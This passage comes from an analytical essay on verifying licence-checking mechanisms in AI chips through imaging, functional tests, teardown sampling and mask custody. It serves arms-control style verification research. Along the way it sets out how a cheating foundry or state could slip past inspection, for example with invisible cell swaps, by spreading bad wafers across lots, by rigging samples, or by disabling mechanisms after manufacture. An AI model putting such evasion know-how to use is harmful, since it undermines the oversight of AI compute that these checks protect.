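Suppose the inspector uses pixels 1 nanometre across to show the edges of wires about 14 nanometres wide clearly. One layer of the H100 would then need 814 trillion pixels. An ordinary electron microscope that spends two microseconds on each pixel would take more than 50 years to photograph the layer. A machine with many beams that captured a billion pixels a second would take about nine and a half days. If six layers needed this much detail, that machine would take about two months of continuous work to photograph one chip. At one byte per pixel, each layer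 would fill more than 800 terabytes.

So microscopes are now fast enough to map a whole leading-edge die, at least for a government willing to devote a very fast one to a single chip. Preparing the die may be harder than imaging it. To see the wiring, a laboratory has to evenly remove layers only tens of nanometres thick across a die about 3 centimetres long. Wherever it removes too much, it loses part of the next layer and needs another chip to see that part. Engineers have stripped 10-nanometre chips in this way and photographed them with a multi-beam microscope. The pictures showed individual vias, but uneven contrast made some of the wires hard for software to trace.

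There would also be more false alarms. If an AI chip had 4 billion cells (a rough guess), the study's rate for 28 nanometres would produce about a million false alarms. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 2,700 hours. Better software would reduce the number, but cells on newer processes may be harder to tell apart.

The Bochum method also leaves out most of what an inspector of AI chips would want to see. It examined only the area containing standard cells, not memories or analogue blocks, and its pictures don't show the wiring. The dishonest repair in the earlier example altered only a wire, so these pictures would not have revealed it. Some of the newest processes also put power wiring on the back of the die, and a laboratory would have to remove that wiring to see the cells from behind.

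These difficulties support Harack and colleagues' doubts about verifying a finished leading-edge chip. However, the blue team had a harder task than an inspector checking only whether the mechanism is missing. One of Ansari's licence-checking blocks has up to 40,000 transistors, which would make up thousands of cells. Even software that missed half of the changed cells would be very unlikely to miss the absence of a whole block. The study's three misses are more relevant to finding a bypass made of a few gates, which is much harder.

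### X-ray images

X-rays can show a chip's wiring with its layers intact. The Bochum paper described X-ray methods as more promising for the future than stripping the layers, but said the research was at an early stage. The passage is quoted in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a thread on Flashbots' forum.

The most detailed method is ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam strikes the chip at many overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each spot. A computer then works out which structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The beam has to be very bright and orderly, so it usually comes from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

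In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team bought an Intel Pentium processor for about $50 and took it to a synchrotron in Switzerland. The X-rays could penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so the team first cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. The team later avoided cutting by tilting a flat chip in the beam and rotating it, and used this technique to image chips made on a 16-nanometre process. As in the Bochum study, the researchers tested the method by putting a small flaw into the design file, and the difference between the file and the image was obvious.

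The method took 30 hours to image a square 0.3 millimetres across at a resolution of 500 nanometres, and 60 hours to image a region 40 micrometres across at 19 nanometres. Mapping the H100 at the 19-nanometre rate would take about 3,500 years. Levi and Aeppli expected brighter synchrotrons to image a square centimetre in under 30 hours, but only at 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to separate the finest wires.

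Resolution has improved since then. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that researchers at the same synchrotron reached 4 nanometres in 2024. They could see individual transistors in part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Fattaruso reported in Physics Today that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to an hour.

Computing is a bottleneck as well as the beam. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* describes a scan of a 25-by-93-micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip. Collecting the data took 12.5 hours, but eight graphics processors then needed 362 hours for the first step of a conventional reconstruction. The paper uses neural networks to shorten the reconstruction.

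Laboratories without a synchrotron have to accept less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) says that commercial X-ray machines typically resolve between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre, and that the industry has no great option for quick in-house images at resolutions below 500 nanometres. The instrument it describes previously needed about 240 hours to image one region of a chip.

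These methods are often called non-destructive because they leave the layers in place, but an AI processor would probably not go back to a data centre afterwards. Levi and Aeppli's team had to remove the Pentium's packaging. *BeST* (2026) describes a synchrotron experiment in Hamburg in which researchers exposed the die of a 40-nanometre microcontroller, thinned it from the back and scanned one region. Too much X-ray exposure can also deform the chip.

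### Examining only the mechanism

Imaging is much more practical when the inspector examines only the licence-checking mechanism. An advanced chip has more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a licence-checking block with 40,000 would fit into a square 20 micrometres across. Levi and Aeppli's team imaged a region twice as wide in 60 hours, at a resolution of 19 nanometres. That would be too coarse for the finest wires, but the newer 4-nanometre method should show them. With 10,000 such blocks on the die, an inspector could examine only a few, preferably chosen at random after the company has handed over the chip.

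Electron microscopes are practical at this scale as well. If the mechanism occupied 1 square millimetre, the fast multi-beam machine could photograph a layer in about 17 minutes. A single-beam microscope would be slow but usable, taking 23 days for each of the finest layers. The laboratory would need to strip only that region evenly and could sacrifice the rest of the die.

A separate guarantee chip is the easiest case. If it measured 10 square millimetres and used a 28-nanometre process, photographing all its cells at the Bochum rate would take about 16 days. Several microscopes could work in parallel, each on its own copy of the chip. Checking the wiring would add time, but the inspector would have examined the whole chip, so no bypass could lie outside the inspected area.

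Examining only the mechanism on an AI die has the same weakness as checking only its part of the masks, because a wire far outside that region could defeat the mechanism. The inspector can follow the mechanism's output wires to the units they control and photograph those units too. This is a reasonable way to confirm known connections, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

### What a mask cannot show

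A finished chip shows the result of every step, including those that use no mask. For example, an image could reveal a vertical connection that an etch failed to open. Levi and Aeppli's images of the Pentium revealed flaws in the vertical connections and roughness on the copper surface. An image also shows which pattern the factory printed, whatever mask or machine it used.

Ordinary images still don't show some results of processing, notably doping. Special electron-microscope methods can make doping visible, but according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, they are likely to be costly and difficult to use across an entire die. They may be worth using on a small mechanism.

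An inspector can also run functional tests on a finished chip by switching it on and trying to use it. To check licensing, the inspector would first try to run calculations on every kind of arithmetic unit without a licence, and none of them should work. The inspector would then load a licence for a small number of operations, confirm that the chip stops when it has used them up, and try the same licence again. Each step is much faster than photographing a chip and doesn't destroy the chip.

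Such tests can reveal problems that any comparison with the layout would miss, such as the rigged random number generator in Petrie's example. If the generator picked at random from only four billion numbers, a tester who requested 200,000 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one twice. A sound 128-bit generator would almost never repeat a number in a test that short.

A tester can also check settings stored in fuses. They can try to open the debugging port, which should fail on a chip in OpenTitan's production state. They can also lower the supply voltage to see whether the chip responds to its tamper alarms.

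A functional test can miss a hidden bypass that nobody triggers, so the inspector also needs the design or a picture of the circuit. Functional tests and imaging work best on the same chip, with the tests first because imaging will probably destroy it. The laboratory can also measure the chip's power use and other electrical properties before opening it. If the circuits match the approved layout, those measurements become a reference for unopened chips. A close match wouldn't prove that another chip is identical, but a chip with clearly different measurements would be a good choice for the next teardown.

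## One production run checked before and after fabrication

A teardown gives an inspector good evidence about one chip. How much it reveals about the other chips depends on how many the inspector opens, how they are chosen, and whether the bad ones come in clusters. A hypothetical order shows the arithmetic.

Suppose a foundry makes 1,000,000 AI chips to one approved design. Each wafer carries 60 dies and each lot has 25 wafers, so a lot yields 1,500 chips. The order takes about 16,667 wafers, or 667 lots, the last one partly full. Assume that every die works, that each package holds one die, and that the foundry has one approved set of 70 masks with no duplicates. A chip is non-compliant, or "bad", if its mechanism is missing, disconnected or bypassed.

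### Drawing chips at random

Aarne and Petrie's sampling rate of one device in 1,000 would mean opening about 1,000 chips from this order. Call the rate p and the number of bad chips n. Each bad chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At one in 1,000, this comes to about 10 per cent for 100 bad chips, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. (Aarne and Petrie give the 63 per cent figure in a footnote, but mislabel the formula as the chance that the sample includes none.)

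The size of the order doesn't appear in the formula. At a fixed rate, 1,000 bad chips are as easy to catch among ten million as among one million, though the laboratory has to open ten times as many chips. The same logic makes small batches awkward. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on detecting malicious circuits, considers a batch of 100,000 chips of which 50 are bad. For a 99 per cent chance of catching one, the laboratory has to destroy 8 per cent of the batch. With 5 bad chips in 10,000, which is the same proportion, it has to destroy 58 per cent. (The exact figures are slightly higher, about 9 and 60 per cent.)

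In the invented order, a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one bad chip would take about 4,600 teardowns if 1,000 chips were bad, and 45,000 if 100 were. Imaging 1,000 whole dies would occupy one fast microscope for about 167 years, at two months per die. Photographing only six layers of a 1-square-millimetre mechanism on each chip would cut this to about 70 days, plus the time to prepare the chips.

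### When the laboratory misses the change

This section has so far assumed that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it opens. Nuclear inspectors don't make that assumption. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes how they plan a sample for each stratum, or group of similar items, and distinguish the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of recognising it.

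If the laboratory identifies a bad chip with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. A q of one half is a reasonable example, because the Bochum team at first missed three of the six swapped cells on its 28-nanometre chip.

This assumes that each miss is bad luck with one chip, such as a speck of dust over the altered cell, and that checking a second copy would correct it. But some misses would repeat. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* found look-alike cells in all four of the Bochum chips' cell libraries. Most were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. A laboratory that can't see such a swap on one chip won't see it on other copies. If there is an even chance that the cheater has used an invisible change, checking more chips can't raise the chance of detection above half.

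| Bad chips | Laboratory identifies all | Misses half, independently | Even chance that the change is invisible on every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |

### Sampling by lot and by wafer

Bad chips from a second mask set would probably come in groups, because factories usually process the wafers in a lot together. An inspector can therefore open one chip from every lot, or 667 in all. If the factory printed a whole lot with the wrong mask, this sample is certain to include a chip from it. A random sample of 667 chips would include one only about 63 per cent of the time.

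The advantage disappears if the factory substitutes a single wafer. Only 60 of that lot's 1,500 chips are bad, so a sample of one chip per lot has a 4 per cent chance of including a bad one, about the same as a random sample of that size. To be certain of including a chip from the bad wafer, the inspector would have to open one chip from each of the 16,667 wafers, or 1.7 per cent of the order.

A cheater who knew about the lot sampling could spread 25 bad wafers over 25 lots, which would cut the chance of the sample including a bad chip from 100 per cent to 64 per cent. But the factory would have to load the unapproved mask 25 times, each time partway through a lot, so custody checks such as a camera or a sealed scanner counter would be more likely to record at least one swap.

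Lot sampling also depends on knowing which lot each chip came from, and the factory normally supplies that information. If the factory labelled the bad lot's chips as coming from many different lots, the inspector's sample would be little better than a random one. If it never declared the bad lot, those chips would not be on the list, so sampling more chips from the list would not find them.

A registry could help detect undeclared chips. Ansari describes one that gives each advanced AI chip a unique identifier and tracks it from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. An inspector who found an unregistered chip in a data centre, or two chips with the same identifier, would have strong evidence of cheating without opening any chips.

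### The mask check on the same order

Scanning the 70 masks takes about 15 days, and inspectors repeat the scan only for replacement or revised masks. If the masks pass and the chain of custody is unbroken, the result applies to the printed circuits on all 1,000,000 dies.

The number of bad chips affects a mask check much less than it affects sampling. If inspectors overlook a second mask, they miss every chip it prints, whether that is 60 or 60,000. Using the mask for longer leaves more exposures to hide, but the mask check has a greater advantage over sampling when the secret run is short, because a sample will usually miss a short run.

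### Combining the two checks

Suppose custody measures miss a second mask set 20 per cent of the time, an invented figure because nobody has measured the real one. Suppose also that the second set printed 1,000 chips, and that the laboratory identifies every bad chip it opens. A one-in-1,000 sample would then miss all the bad chips 37 per cent of the time. If the two failures are independent, both checks fail in 0.20 × 0.37, or about 7 per cent, of cases, and at least one check detects the second set in the other 93 per cent.

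With 100 bad chips, the combined figure would be 82 per cent, nearly all of it due to custody. With 3,000, it would be 99 per cent.

Harack and colleagues use the same multiplication for parallel checks, and stress that it requires the checks to be independent. Aarne and Petrie describe the layers of their oversight plan as "largely independent". To get a compromised batch through, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, rig the random routing to send the batch to a corrupt testing site, and then hope the final sample missed it.

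That seems a fair description of the problem facing a few corrupt employees, but a government that controls the factory is in a better position. If it can hide a mask, it can perhaps also learn which chips the inspectors have chosen and replace them with good ones on the way to the laboratory. Both checks may also rely on the factory's list of lots and the same approved layout, so an error in either the list or the layout could defeat both checks.

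Suppose that whoever evades custody can also rig the sample half the time. Sampling would then catch only 32 per cent of what custody missed, and the combined detection rate would fall from 93 to 86 per cent. If they could always rig the sample, the rate would fall to 80 per cent, the same as custody without teardowns.

Inspectors can make the failures more independent by choosing chips from customers' data centres, using a random draw that the factory can't predict. They could also have one state watch the masks and another run the laboratory.

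Whether a 93 per cent chance of being caught is enough depends on who is cheating. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Those odds would presumably deter such a party, but they might not deter a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage before anyone finished the teardowns.

### Five ways the order could go wrong

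Each check works best against a different kind of cheating. The numbers of affected chips below are assumptions, and the sampling percentages are correct only if the laboratory identifies every bad chip it opens.

| What went wrong | Bad chips | Design, mask and custody checks | Sample of finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism absent from the design | 1,000,000 | Should catch it before anyone makes masks | One chip is enough |
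| Data altered after approval | 1,000,000 | Should catch it if inspectors kept their own approved layout | One chip is enough if the change is visible |
| Undeclared revision after lot 400 | 400,000 | Should catch it if custody reveals the new masks | Ten random chips give a 99% chance |
| Second mask set used for one lot | 1,500 | 80% | 78% at one in 1,000; certain with one chip per lot if the lot records are true |
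| Mechanism disabled after manufacture | Any number | Cannot catch it | Works only on chips drawn after the change |

If the mechanism is missing from the design, every chip lacks the same circuit, so opening 1,000 chips would reveal no more than opening one. Comparing a chip with the designer's faulty layout would show nothing wrong, but a functional test should reveal that the mechanism is missing. Wafers take about three months to process, so if the check waits for finished chips, the factory may have hundreds of lots under way by the time the first chip reaches the laboratory.

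Altering the data after approval may not take a large conspiracy. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* points out that an outsider who intercepts the layout file, or one foundry employee with access to it, could swap a few cells. The factory would then unknowingly build the change into every chip. Any sampled chip would contain the change, but the laboratory may fail to recognise it. The mask check is stronger here because two cells that look alike from the back of a chip still differ somewhere in the shapes on their masks.

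**Undeclared revision.** With 40 per cent of the order affected, even a tiny sample will include some revised chips. The laboratory has to photograph the wiring, though, because many revisions change only the wiring. It may also find an innocent repair that the company should have declared, and the inspectors would then have to review it after 400,000 chips had already been made.

**Second mask set.** Ashok and colleagues note that a foundry sabotaging chips wouldn't need to know which ones contained its hidden circuit, because it could later trigger all of them at once. But a cheater who wants unlicensed chips for a secret project has to collect them, and Aarne and Petrie's random allocation makes this difficult. If the 1,500 bad chips were scattered through the order, a customer who bought 10,000 chips would receive about 15 bad ones.

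*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a chip's own users could attack its mechanism after manufacture, and that governments may have strong economic or military reasons to disable one covertly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doubts that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand such attacks. It notes that most designers of high-performance chips don't have leading outside experts attack their products, and that fixing a flaw could require replacing millions of chips.

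Inspectors would have to keep sampling chips after they were in use. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but argues that most such attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide. Shavit's plan, like Baker's, therefore relies on random inspections, either on site or at a neutral location.

A chip can be used again after inspection, so inspectors can draw a new sample every year. If 1,000 chips stayed disabled and inspectors always recognised the damage, sampling one in 1,000 chips would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one disabled chip in one round and 95 per cent over three. A change to firmware or fuses might leave no physical damage, so inspectors would also need to test the mechanism.

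### How many bad chips matter?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar question about nuclear material. It uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency defines detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defective items add up to that quantity.

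An AI agreement could likewise name a number of chips, n, and a required chance of detection, P. For an order of N chips, the number to open is then

ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − qn/N)

If the parties wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad chips, inspectors would open about 2,300 chips from this order, or 4,600 if the laboratory had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing each bad chip. The choice of formula hardly matters, because the IAEA's approximation requires at most three more items than an exact calculation in the cases relevant to safeguards. Agreeing on n is harder, because it depends on what the parties fear.

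Training a large model in secret takes many chips. Shavit calculated that a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 4,030 H100s a year, assuming perfect efficiency. If a cheater needed that many bad chips from the order, a one-in-1,000 sample would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. Real training is less efficient, so the cheater would need more. But repeating the run that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would take only ten H100s a year, and the sample would have a 99 per cent chance of missing them all. Shavit acknowledges that faster chips and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of capability.

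A cheater gains little by spreading the chips across several sites or orders. Scher and Thiergart warn that exempting small data centres from inspection is risky, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Where the chips go later doesn't affect a sample taken at the factory. If the cheater took 400 bad chips from each of ten orders, each order's sample would have only a 33 per cent chance of including one, but there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the ten samples did.

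Forbidden uses of an existing model are harder to police by sampling chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few compromised chips would allow some illicit deployment or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), though larger-scale use would take more. If 100 chips are compromised, a one-in-1,000 sample has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them.

An attacker may need only one compromised chip to steal a powerful model. The same sample would then have a 0.1 per cent chance of including that chip. For a 99 per cent chance, inspectors would have to destroy 990,000 of the million chips, so destructive sampling cannot affordably counter this threat.

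It is probably better to design the system so that one bad chip can't compromise it. As one option for flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. If each bloc made a million processors, including one that could leak a model, and the factory paired them at random, the chance of the two bad ones ending up in the same device would be one in a million. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure that protects the comparison between the two processors.
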